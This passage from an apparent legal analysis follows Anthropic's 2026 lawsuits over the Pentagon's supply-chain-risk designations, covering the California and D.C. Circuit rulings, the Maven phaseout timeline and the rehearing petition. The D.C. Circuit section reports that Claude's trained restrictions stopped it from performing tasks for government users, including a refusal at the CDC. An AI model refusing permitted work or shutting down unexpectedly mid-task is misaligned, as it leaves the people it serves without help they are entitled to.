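The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, since it could not recover lost revenue from the government even if it won. But they thought the loss was limited, quoting Amodei's public assurance that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers and noting that his refusal seemed to have brought the company new business. He had told employees that Claude was second in the app store. The judges also saw no sign that Anthropic had become more cautious in what it said.

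In weighing the government's interests, the judges emphasized the war with Iran. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for regular new versions of Claude with built-in safeguards, and the two had recently disagreed about whether the existing usage policy allowed certain military uses. Relations were so bad that Amodei had described some of the Pentagon's statements as "just straight up lies". The judges wrote that making the military keep dealing with Anthropic under those conditions would be "a substantial judicial imposition on military operations".

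That conclusion assumes that a stay would have forced the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin's injunction, issued 13 days earlier, suggests that it would not have, because that order suspended a designation but left the Pentagon free to drop the product. The judges' reasoning was stronger on contractors. Without the Section 4713 designation, the Pentagon would have needed another legal way to keep Claude out of its contractors' work.

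The judges agreed to decide the case quickly and scheduled a hearing for 19 May. They told both sides to address whether the court could hear the case and whether the Pentagon had taken any specific action that the law allowed the court to review. They also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. The September ruling relied on what Anthropic does before delivery, when it trains the model.

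### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims in a 59-page order. Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, which a judge can give when the two sides agree on the facts that matter.

#### Retaliation

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Under the test Lin used, Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

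Government lawyers argued that the case involved a contract negotiation and no speech. Lin disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic had been telling the public what limits it thought the government should observe in using advanced AI, and that this was a matter of public concern even though it had come up in contract talks.

Lin relied mostly on the government's own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had cited the company's public quarrel with the Pentagon in his memorandum as a reason to distrust Anthropic. She also thought it made little sense to announce the penalty on social media, before officials had made the findings the law requires, unless the aim was to make an example of the company.

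The government said it had acted only because Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin answered that the government had praised the company for two years while the restrictions were in place, and that the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public.

Courts apply a more lenient test to the government when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin refused to apply the lenient test because cutting a company off from every agency, and from the private business of every military contractor, goes far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under it too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had declined to say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

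#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something a person or company has a right to. Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to be considered for federal work, and that these losses together entitled the company to due process. She cited a nine-day-old decision in which the D.C. Circuit had found a similar loss for Hesai, which the government had put on a list of Chinese military companies.

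The government could skip advance notice only if it had an urgent reason, and Lin found none. The Pentagon decides when to install a new Claude model, so it could have heard Anthropic's side before accepting another one. She also thought a hearing would have made a difference, because Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding about its access to Claude that Michael's main fear rested on.

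#### The meaning of supply-chain risk

Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She pointed out that many technology vendors could slip something harmful into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having questioned the Pentagon and publicly explained why it would not accept the terms. If that made a supplier a potential adversary, the law would hardly restrict the secretary at all.

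Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives, and neither did the identical letters he sent to six congressional committees. The risk assessment came from the wrong official. The government called all this harmless error, meaning mistakes that did not affect the result. Lin disagreed because these checks were central to the designation process.

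#### Arbitrary action

A court can also set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious", for example if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or its explanation contradicts the evidence. The standard is lenient, but Lin held that the Pentagon failed it. She found its reasons implausible and probably a pretext, partly because they had changed during the lawsuit.

The timing also counted against the Pentagon. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the designation the day after that. The government cited a Supreme Court case in which an official had also started with a preferred result, but the agency in that case had taken six weeks to decide.

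#### What Anthropic lost, and the relief it won

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order was ultra vires, or beyond his legal powers. Lin wrote that the company had mentioned the relevant purchasing laws only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and denied Anthropic due process.

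Another claim concerned the agencies that had obeyed Trump. Anthropic won it against the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies, including the State Department and the Treasury. It lost against five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because it had not shown that their actions were final. Lin also ruled in favor of four bodies that had taken no part, such as the Social Security Administration.

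The judge vacated the Section 3252 designation, which canceled it, and decided on a permanent injunction to keep agencies from carrying out Trump's order again. The government had asked her to return the designation to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force meanwhile. She refused because its faults went well beyond procedure. She also refused to delay the injunction by a week, noting that the government had complied with the earlier one for five months without identifying any harm.

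The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) notes the other limit in its subtitle, which refers to "the Designation It Leaves Standing". In early September, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on Anthropic, Michael said that the company remained a designated supply-chain risk. He was right, because the Section 4713 designation had been in force since March and Lin had no authority over it.

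### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one, with Katsas writing the opinion, Rao joining it and Henderson dissenting. The judges had already seemed divided at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government reported that Katsas worried about Claude being "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", while Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

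#### The statute

The judges disagreed about what it means under Section 4713 to "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic had argued that only hostile acts count, but Katsas thought the words were broader in their ordinary meaning. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes his definitions, neither of which requires a bad motive: to manipulate something is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to deny something is to "decline to grant or allow" it.

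On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests, even openly, is manipulating it and denying some of its functions. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach a deployed model therefore helped its case much less. Katsas replied that the company influences each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that are "trapped in amber". He has a point, because models improve so quickly that a military refusing every update would soon have an outdated one. But the Pentagon could also have avoided that problem by changing suppliers, which did not require a finding of danger.

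Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. He also cited the dispute over an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

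The refusals probably include the one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. They are evidence that a developer's training can interfere with government work, but weaker evidence that it would do so on the battlefield, because the agency was using the commercial model and Claude Gov refuses less.

The law also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Katsas accepted that the secretary could choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. This reason is practical and better than any Lin found in the record of her case, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not have started with a narrower rule, such as one covering only weapons and command systems.

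#### The missing notice

Anthropic argued that Hegseth had no urgent reason to designate it without warning. Katsas held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, the company had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider.

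This argument is less convincing than it sounds. By June, Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, canceled the contracts and defended the designation in two courts. An official is much less likely to change his mind at that point than before he announces anything. In the Hesai case, the same court had said it could not presume that a chance to respond before the decision would have made no difference. But Hegseth had Anthropic's full technical reply by June and didn't change his mind.

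Katsas rejected the due process claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and so could hear from Anthropic afterwards. The Pentagon's use of Claude in the war weakens the argument that it had to act quickly to prevent sabotage. A somewhat better reason would be to stop contractors from building Claude into more of the Pentagon's software.

#### The First Amendment

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces much of this part of the opinion. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but not that the speech had caused the exclusion.

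Katsas based this on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it an award in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026. It acted only after Amodei refused the contract term. Katsas discounted the insults in Hegseth's post because such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether a government action is lawful. He read the post as mainly a complaint about contract terms.

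#### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought that Section 4713 did not cover Anthropic's conduct, so she had no need to consider the First Amendment. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, apparently by mistake.)

Congress had listed "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggested to her that it meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. The law's history supported this reading. She concluded that Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

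She also found the majority's reading odd because, under it, a contractor willing and able to enforce such restrictions would be certain to manipulate the product, rather than merely pose a risk of doing so. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The wording partly supports both readings. "Otherwise manipulate" suggests that the acts listed before it are examples of manipulation, and most of those acts are hostile, which supports Henderson's reading. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of them, and it wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which supports Katsas's. Henderson's reading is closer to what people normally mean by a supply-chain risk.

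### How two courts read the same events differently

The two rulings are formally compatible because a company can fall outside Section 3252, which covers sabotage by adversaries, and still fall within Section 4713, which covers manipulation by any person. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. Lin's reasoning about covert acts would apply to Section 4713 only if Henderson was right about what "manipulate" means.

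The judges' disagreement about retaliation is harder to explain by the statutes, because the same First Amendment applies in both courts. Both judges relied on the same post by Hegseth. Lin took his accusation that Anthropic was trying to "strong-arm" the military to mean public pressure. Katsas emphasized Hegseth's description of the company's behavior as a textbook case of "how not to do business" with the Pentagon.

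They also drew opposite conclusions from the talks. Katsas thought the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating after Amodei's essay showed that it did not mind his opinions. Lin thought officials were working toward a private deal while their superiors prepared a public punishment. Michael's email of 4 March fits Lin's account better, because he told Amodei they were "very close" after the Pentagon had designated the company.

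The timing can't settle the question, because Amodei both refused the contract and publicly criticized the Pentagon in his statement of 26 February, and Hegseth reacted to it the next day. Michael's memorandum doesn't settle it either, because he holds both the refusal and the criticism against the company.

Because the evidence was mixed, the burden of proof mattered a great deal. Lin required the government to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet, while Katsas asked whether Anthropic had proved that its speech caused the exclusion. They were also judging different measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon would exclude a supplier from its own work, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor had to stop using it in its commercial business. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore strongest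 for Trump's order and Hegseth's ban, which Katsas did not have to judge.

### CCIA's criticism, and the best answer to it

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had supported Anthropic in court. In its article of 2 October, Burke Kappler argued that the ruling had turned a safeguard against malicious foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". Technology companies usually sell their products under licenses that restrict how customers use them. If the Pentagon can treat such restrictions as a security risk, a company can no longer negotiate freely, because a refusal could cost it far more than the contract.

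The ruling may also discourage companies from speaking publicly, as Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested. Katsas found no retaliation in Anthropic's case, but contractors who read his opinion would still have good reason to keep their disagreements with the Pentagon private.

The best answer to CCIA is that if a model refuses a task during an operation, the troops are in the same trouble whether its developer is hostile or principled. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, made a related argument against Lin's ruling in August. He agreed that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, but thought she had discounted what the Pentagon needs to be able to demand from a supplier of critical AI.

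The Pentagon's ordinary powers may also have been too weak. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, noted that the Pentagon had used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship through normal procurement channels. Those channels work well for a direct contract, but most of the Pentagon's use of Claude came through other companies. Lin mentioned a rule that bars contractors from giving a debarred company subcontracts over $45,000, but it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might well include Claude.

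This is a good defense of the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its contractors' work, but it doesn't do much to answer CCIA's main concern, which is how far the majority's definition reaches. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI says it keeps control of the safety software around the models it supplies to the Pentagon. By the majority's reasoning, these companies also manipulate their products, and they avoid a designation mainly because the secretary doesn't object to their terms.

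The law still requires written findings and notice, and a company can still go to court. But the court deferred heavily to Hegseth on whether a milder measure would have worked, and it excused the missing notice because he later refused to change his mind. If future panels do the same, these limits will do little to protect a company.

### The designation's status while the removal went on

The Pentagon had a valid legal basis for excluding Anthropic throughout the removal, although the rulings changed the status of the other measures.

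| Date | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation | Trump's order to all agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | In force | In force | In force |
| 26 March | Suspended | In force | Suspended |
| 8 April | Suspended | In force, stay refused | Suspended |
| 27 August | Canceled | In force | Permanently blocked |
| 25 September | Canceled | Upheld | Permanently blocked |

Even if Anthropic had won both cases, the Pentagon could have replaced Claude in its own systems, such as Maven, through an ordinary purchasing decision. The Section 4713 designation mattered more for contractors, because it let the Pentagon bar Claude from their work on its contracts without negotiating with each one.

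Lin's rulings had their clearest effect outside the Pentagon. Civilian agencies no longer had to obey Trump's order, though they did not have to resume using Claude. Lin also ruled that Hegseth could not punish military contractors for using Claude in their commercial business.

The D.C. Circuit ruled four days before the Pentagon's 29 September deadline for finishing the removal. Michael had already estimated that the removal from classified systems was about 90% complete, so a ruling for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent most of it. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED reported that the designation would now remain in place indefinitely and that appeals in both cases could take years. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case.

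## The Pentagon's October statement and the evidence about Maven

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to outlets in several other countries that relayed the report. The Pentagon issued its statement only after journalists asked how it was actually using Claude, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* ("Anthropic is blacklisted but still on duty", 2026). Anthropic declined to comment.

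As these outlets relay it, the statement was very short, and the Pentagon gave no date for its last use of Claude. "Ceased" would be accurate whether the last prompt was sent in June or on Friday, 2 October.

The Pentagon also didn't say whether its statement covered contractors. Its removal order applied to their defense work too. But if the statement described only the Pentagon's own systems, it could have been true even while a contractor was still using Claude on an Army project that week.

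The reports also don't mention any exceptions. In August the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, still had permission to use Anthropic's products. Taken literally, the October statement means the agency had stopped using them within a few weeks. It's at least as likely that the press office was describing the general phaseout and left the agency out.

It is also unclear what the Pentagon counted as a product. The parts of Maven that developers had built with Claude Code could keep running on another company's model after Claude itself was removed.

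### The calendar

Hegseth's six-month deadline expired on 27 August. The BBC published the Pentagon's statement 39 days later, 220 days after the order. Two later deadlines that the Pentagon had set also passed between the August deadline and the statement's publication.

| Date | Event | Days since the order | Days before the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth order the phaseout | 0 | 220 |
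| 27 August | Hegseth's six months end | 181 | 39 |
| 2 September | Deadline in the first removal memorandum | 187 | 33 |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of the classified work has moved | 195 | 25 |
| 29 September | Deadline in the second removal memorandum | 214 | 6 |
| 5 October | The BBC publishes the statement | 220 | 0 |

The delay was five and a half weeks, and Claude's use ended a little over seven months after the designation. Some reports exaggerate the delay. 정 put it at about two months and the end of Claude's use at eight months after the designation, apparently by counting by calendar month, from August to October and from February to October. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), from a Spanish news site, correctly gives the delay as "more than a month".

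The 39 days run until the Pentagon's statement, not until the military's last use of Claude. If the BBC's sources were right that the military was still using Claude the week before the statement, the last use fell between 28 September and 4 October, 32 to 38 days after Hegseth's time limit expired. If they were wrong, the last use could have been earlier.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon was late by its own rules. Davies' second memorandum, of 2 April, allowed use of Claude until 29 September. An analyst who used it on 28 September would have gone against Hegseth's public promise but complied with the department's order then in force.

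Qué! complained in its headline that nobody had explained the missing month. Formally, the April memorandum accounts for 33 of the 39 days. But Davies may not have meant to give anyone more time, since she probably reissued the order so that it would no longer rely on the suspended designation. Breaking Defense revealed the new deadline only in July, which may explain why most reports in October still measured the delay from August.

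### Why a built-in model is slow to remove

According to hronika.info, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official and a senior analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that a model embedded this deeply is part of a complex system, so removing it completely from a closed network takes considerable time and engineering.

In March she had told Scientific American that Claude appeared only in certain places in the classified environment. The magazine added that engineers would have to remove each integration separately.

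Suppose one Maven tool summarizes reports, another answers questions about uploaded documents, and a third compares new intelligence with old every night. Each may send its own requests to Claude, with its own prompts. Engineers can move the first two to ChatGPT in an afternoon if the prompts carry over well, then spend weeks on the third because its output no longer fits the next step in the workflow. During those weeks, an official could reasonably say that most of Maven had moved, even as an analyst who depends on the nightly comparison said that it still ran on Claude, also with reason.

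A former defense official similarly told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integration is painful, according to the Taiwanese news report *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). The official may well have been Kahn, since she fits the description.

Her explanation makes the delay easier to believe. It also gives a reason to expect remnants of Claude in a system that officials describe as finished, but it is not evidence that there were any. She does not say in either account when Claude left Maven.

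### The two accounts

According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September that "all of the Maven Smart Systems or Palantir work has been transitioned months ago." By this official account, the remaining tenth of the classified work was outside Maven and Palantir, and Michael expected to finish moving it by the end of the month.

The BBC's sources, who included former military officials and contractors, gave a very different account. According to hronika.info, they said the military had been actively using Claude as late as the previous week to analyze data and intelligence, and in operations against Iran. 吳 writes that several sources described such use continuing until early October. The dates agree, because the week before Monday, 5 October, ran from 28 September to 4 October.

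Neither outlet quotes a source who connects Maven to that week. But 吳 says the work continued in the military's main intelligence and data system, where Claude helped sort satellite and drone imagery and identify potential targets. That describes Maven, so the reporting probably does conflict with what Michael said.

The discrepancy is also too large for slightly outdated information to explain. In late May, Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by The Star, that the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven for its Iran operations. If that was right, and "months ago" meant at least two months, Maven moved off Claude between late May and about 10 July. Claude would then have been gone from Maven for at least eleven weeks when the BBC's sources said the military was still using it.

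Bloomberg's sentence was background in an article about testing other models, and the reporter may have carried it over from earlier coverage. If the move happened earlier, the gap would be even longer.

#### Michael's position

Michael is the only named source for when Maven moved. As the Pentagon's senior technology official, he could ask for a progress report at any time, and insiders would easily recognize a false claim about a system with tens of thousands of users. He also volunteered that a tenth of the work was unfinished, which someone trying to hide a delay would be unlikely to do.

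But Michael had a large stake in the result. He wrote the risk memorandum against Anthropic and had spent months arguing that the Pentagon could do without the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 2 September, "We trust Anthropic," and Michael publicly contradicted him the next day, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). A week later he told reporters that the move away from Anthropic had "been great".

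The D.C. Circuit had also not yet ruled. At the same conference, Michael called that case the more important of the two and said he expected a decision within a month or two. In that case, the government was arguing that the danger had been too urgent for Hegseth to give Anthropic notice first. With a ruling expected soon, it would have been awkward for Michael to admit that the military's main targeting platform was still running Claude six months later.

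None of this shows that he was wrong. But "transitioned" is a vague word, he was speaking to a small group without preparation, and the most generous reading of the word served all his interests.

#### The BBC's sources

The contractors among the BBC's sources could have seen Claude in use themselves if they worked on Maven or connected tools. The former officials had left the Pentagon, so unless they had since joined a contractor, they were probably repeating what people inside had told them. Several matching accounts are stronger evidence than one, but not by as much if the sources all heard it from the same colleague.

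The sources' interests are harder to judge because they are anonymous. A contractor that had built its tools around Claude might want the phaseout to look like a failure, while one that was paid to install the replacements would want it to look like a success. Some of the former officials may dislike the policy. But the sources took a risk by discussing current operations on a classified system, which makes it less likely that they only wanted to embarrass Michael about a date.

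The Pentagon's answer to the BBC gives the sources' account some indirect support. If Claude had left Maven in June, a spokesperson could have said so and settled the journalists' questions. According to the other outlets, the Pentagon said only that it had stopped using Claude, which doesn't contradict the sources. This is weak evidence, since press offices often refuse to discuss classified systems, and a summary in another language can easily omit a sentence.

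Palantir ought to know when the replacement was finished. Sankar's October statement that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI supports the claim that the work was eventually done, but it doesn't show when.

### Explanations that could reconcile them

Both accounts could be roughly true. The explanations below are possibilities, and no official or named source has confirmed any of them.

The engineers may have made another model the default in Maven during the summer while leaving Claude available. New queries would then have gone to ChatGPT or Grok, and Claude would have kept answering queries from workflows that they had not yet rebuilt. Several pieces of evidence fit this. Grok was in use within Maven by June, according to Stanley's sworn statement, and in September Michael described Maven's users comparing it with ChatGPT and Claude. In May a senior official had told Bloomberg that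 the Pentagon wanted operators to have several models to choose from, and a platform built for that could easily have kept Claude for a while.

Another possibility is that the work finished at different times on different networks. The military keeps secret and top-secret material on separate networks, and engineers normally have to install and approve software on each one. Michael may have been thinking of the network with the most users. There is no public evidence about which network was the last to have Claude removed, so this is little more than a guess.

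There is better evidence that Maven's users did not all give up Claude at once. On 20 March Colonel Arlon Smith told Janes, a defense publisher, that the Marine Corps would not be using Claude in Maven because the department had issued guidance against it. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reported the interview three weeks after the phaseout began, when the military was still using Claude in the Iran war. If practice differed that much in March, it could still have differed in September. The commands fighting Iran could have been among the last to change, because they had the most to lose if a replacement failed.

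Contractors' own tools might also explain the difference. A company other than Palantir could have built software that sent Maven data to Claude and returned a summary. Michael might not have counted that as Maven work, though an analyst reading the summary probably would have. Such a tool is less likely on a classified network, where every connection needs approval, than in ordinary office software.

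Or Davies may have granted one of the exemptions that Alper reported in March. Wartime intelligence work would easily count as mission-critical, but it would have been hard to argue there was no viable alternative once Maven's users had both Grok and ChatGPT. An exemption still in force on 5 October would also have made the Pentagon's blanket statement untrue.

The simplest explanation is that the BBC's sources were describing the unfinished tenth of the classified work, and outlets summarizing the BBC's article did not clearly separate it from the rest. In that case there was no conflict, because Michael had said openly that this part would take until the end of September. This explanation fits the dates very well but fits the description of the work less well, since sorting drone footage and finding targets is what Maven does.

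The first explanation, a new default with some Claude workflows left over, seems the most likely. It requires no secret exemption or hidden contractor, and Kahn's account suggests the removal would go this way. If it is right, Michael still exaggerated when he said "all", and so did the sources if they implied that Maven as a whole still depended on Claude.

### Records that would settle the matter

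Software that sends prompts to several models normally records which model received each one and when. A list of the dates when Maven last sent Claude a prompt on each network would answer the question directly, and it would not have to include the prompts. The risk scores recorded for Claude Gov's prompts would also show when the prompts stopped, if the Pentagon kept the scores with their dates.

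Palantir's configuration records would show when engineers changed the default model and when they disabled the connection to Claude. If those two dates were months apart, both Michael and the BBC's sources would have had good grounds for what they said. Davies' office would have a record of any exemptions.

The contractors' inventories and certificates would help with the tools outside Palantir's control, but they would be less reliable, because a company that didn't know its software contained Claude could not have reported it. Anthropic's files would be even less useful, since they would show only when Anthropic last delivered a model.

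The lawsuits are unlikely to lead to the release of these records. The judges were reviewing whether Hegseth acted lawfully when he designated Anthropic and when he refused to reconsider, and neither question depends on what Maven was running in September. A congressional committee or the Pentagon's inspector general could ask for the logs.

Coverage later in October did not resolve the conflict. On 12 October, 吳 repeated that the military had used Claude into the start of the month and also gave the official figure of 90%, without trying to reconcile the two. On 20 October, Qué! still described the delay as unexplained. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published a date for Claude's last use in Maven, and the BBC does not appear to have corrected its account.

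## The rehearing request and Anthropic's standing with the government, October to December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its September ruling upholding the Section 4713 designation, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). The three judges would reach a different result only if Katsas or Rao switched sides, so Anthropic's realistic hope is the full court.

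The D.C. Circuit has 11 active judges, and it grants a rehearing only if a majority of those eligible to take part vote for one, as they did in June in *In re Donald J. Trump* (2026). The winning side normally answers a petition only if the court asks it to, and such a request is often the first sign that the court is interested. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) found no government answer as of 14 October. A Pentagon spokesperson told CNBC that the department does not comment on pending litigation.

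If the full court agrees to rehear a case, it normally cancels the panel's judgment and schedules a new argument. It did both in December 2025 in a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025). Canceling the judgment in Anthropic's case would remove Katsas's broad definition of "manipulate" and immediately help other AI companies that restrict how customers use their models.

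Granting rehearing would not lift the designation. The CFPB panel had thrown out an injunction, which the challengers recovered when the full court canceled that panel's judgment. Anthropic has no such order to recover, because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation. The Pentagon could keep excluding the company while the full court considered the case.

The petition challenges both the Pentagon's original designation of Anthropic in March and Hegseth's refusal on 3 June to withdraw it. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported the second challenge on 18 June, and the court joined the two cases six days later. Without the second challenge, the June decision might still have stood even if the judges had cancelled the March decision for lack of notice.

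### The four arguments

Anthropic argues that the case raises "questions of exceptional importance" and that the ruling conflicts with decisions of the Supreme Court, the D.C. Circuit and the California court. The conflict with the California court is the weakest of these grounds, because a trial court's ruling does not bind the D.C. Circuit and Katsas had said he did not dispute Lin's reading of the older law.

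Anthropic says the majority's reading of the statute gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026) supports this argument in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objecting that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats from the one the Pentagon described. He concedes that hearings and committee reports cannot settle a case by themselves, but notes that Supreme Court justices with different approaches to interpretation have recently been willing to look beyond a law's text.

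Anthropic would gain the most by winning the argument over the meaning of "manipulate." If the full court adopted Henderson's view that the word means deliberate subversion, the Pentagon could not designate the company again for openly enforcing its restrictions.

Anthropic would gain less by winning its argument about notice. It says Hegseth skipped the required warning by invoking urgency "in a single conclusory sentence", and that the majority was wrong to call any error harmless. If the full court agreed, the Pentagon could send a proper notice, wait 30 days for a reply, and designate Anthropic again. It could also argue that it had already considered the company's reply before the June decision.

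The due process argument has the same limitation. Anthropic says that under D.C. Circuit precedents, the government must give notice before a national-security designation unless it shows a particular need to withhold it. The company complains that an American company with a history of government work got "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".

The comparison is probably to a 2001 case about an Iranian opposition group that the State Department had designated as a terrorist organization. The D.C. Circuit held that the department should have heard from the group first, but left the designation in place while the department did so. If the full court did the same, Anthropic would get a new hearing but remain excluded in the meantime.

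To support its free speech argument, Anthropic cites Hegseth's references to the company's "ideology" and "defective altruism", as well as the "sanctimonious rhetoric" that Lin had emphasized. "Defective altruism" is a pun on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI safety. Katsas read Hegseth's post as a complaint about contract terms, but "ideology" and "defective altruism" are harder to explain that way because they attack what the company believes.

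They still don't prove that Hegseth would have spared Anthropic if it had refused his terms quietly. He had set the deadline and threatened the designation before Amodei published his refusal. But if Anthropic did win on this point, the win could protect it for longer than a win on procedure would, because a second designation by the same secretary would face immediate suspicion.

### The supporters

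Leon Panetta, who led the CIA and then the Pentagon under President Barack Obama, urged the full court to take the case, as did other former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. They probably filed their briefs on 20 October, since Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* gives the day as a Tuesday and supporters normally have a week to file after a petition. According to Law360, they argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the government's global lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching.

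The claim about America's lead addresses the Pentagon's case more directly. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's restrictions as a danger to the military, and Panetta can say from experience whether a defense secretary needs suppliers that don't impose such restrictions. The theologians' argument is less useful in court. It may show that Anthropic's restrictions rest on serious moral grounds, but Katsas had already accepted that the company meant well and ruled that this made no difference.

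All of these groups had been involved in the case before. In March, Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) had backed Anthropic's request for a stay, and in April, Panetta and the Institute for Security and Technology had filed a brief together. Anthropic counts 15 supporting briefs in its petition, including one from 149 former judges. Employees of OpenAI and Google had also backed the company in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket lists only one brief for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

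That imbalance shows how widely the designation has worried people outside the AI industry. But it is poor evidence of how the judges will vote, because the panel already had most of these briefs when it ruled against Anthropic.

### Whether the full court will take the case

The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

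Three cases in eight years are limited evidence, especially because a list of reversals leaves out the petitions that failed. Rehearings by the full court are also rare. Law360's *En Banc DC Circ. Eyes Court Power Over FEC* described a case about the Federal Election Commission as the court's first since 2021.

The court's recent record supports Morse better than its long-run average does. Fox News' *AG Pam Bondi accuses district court judges of playing 'whack-a-mole'* reports that in April 2025 the court voted 7–4 to restore two board members whom Trump had fired, reversing a panel that had sided with him. Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc In Clean Energy Grants Termination Suit* (2025) reports that in December 2025, besides the CFPB case, the court agreed to rehear a dispute over canceled clean-energy grants. The administration's opponents also requested the June 2026 rehearing.

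Democratic presidents appointed seven of the 11 judges. Henderson, a Republican appointee, has already said the law does not cover what Anthropic did. If she voted for a rehearing and every judge took part, Anthropic would need five more votes.

Another reason for the full court to step in is that only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under Section 4713, so no other appeals court can disagree with Katsas. His definition will apply to every technology company that sells to the government unless his colleagues or the Supreme Court overrule him, or Congress changes the law.

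But the full court has also let panel rulings against challengers stand in prominent cases. Gwynne Wilcox, one of the board members who won the 7–4 vote in 2025, later lost before another panel. In January 2026 the full court refused to set that decision aside, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Labor Board Member Denied Full DC Circuit Review of Firing* (2026). She had asked the judges to hold her case until the Supreme Court decided a related one.

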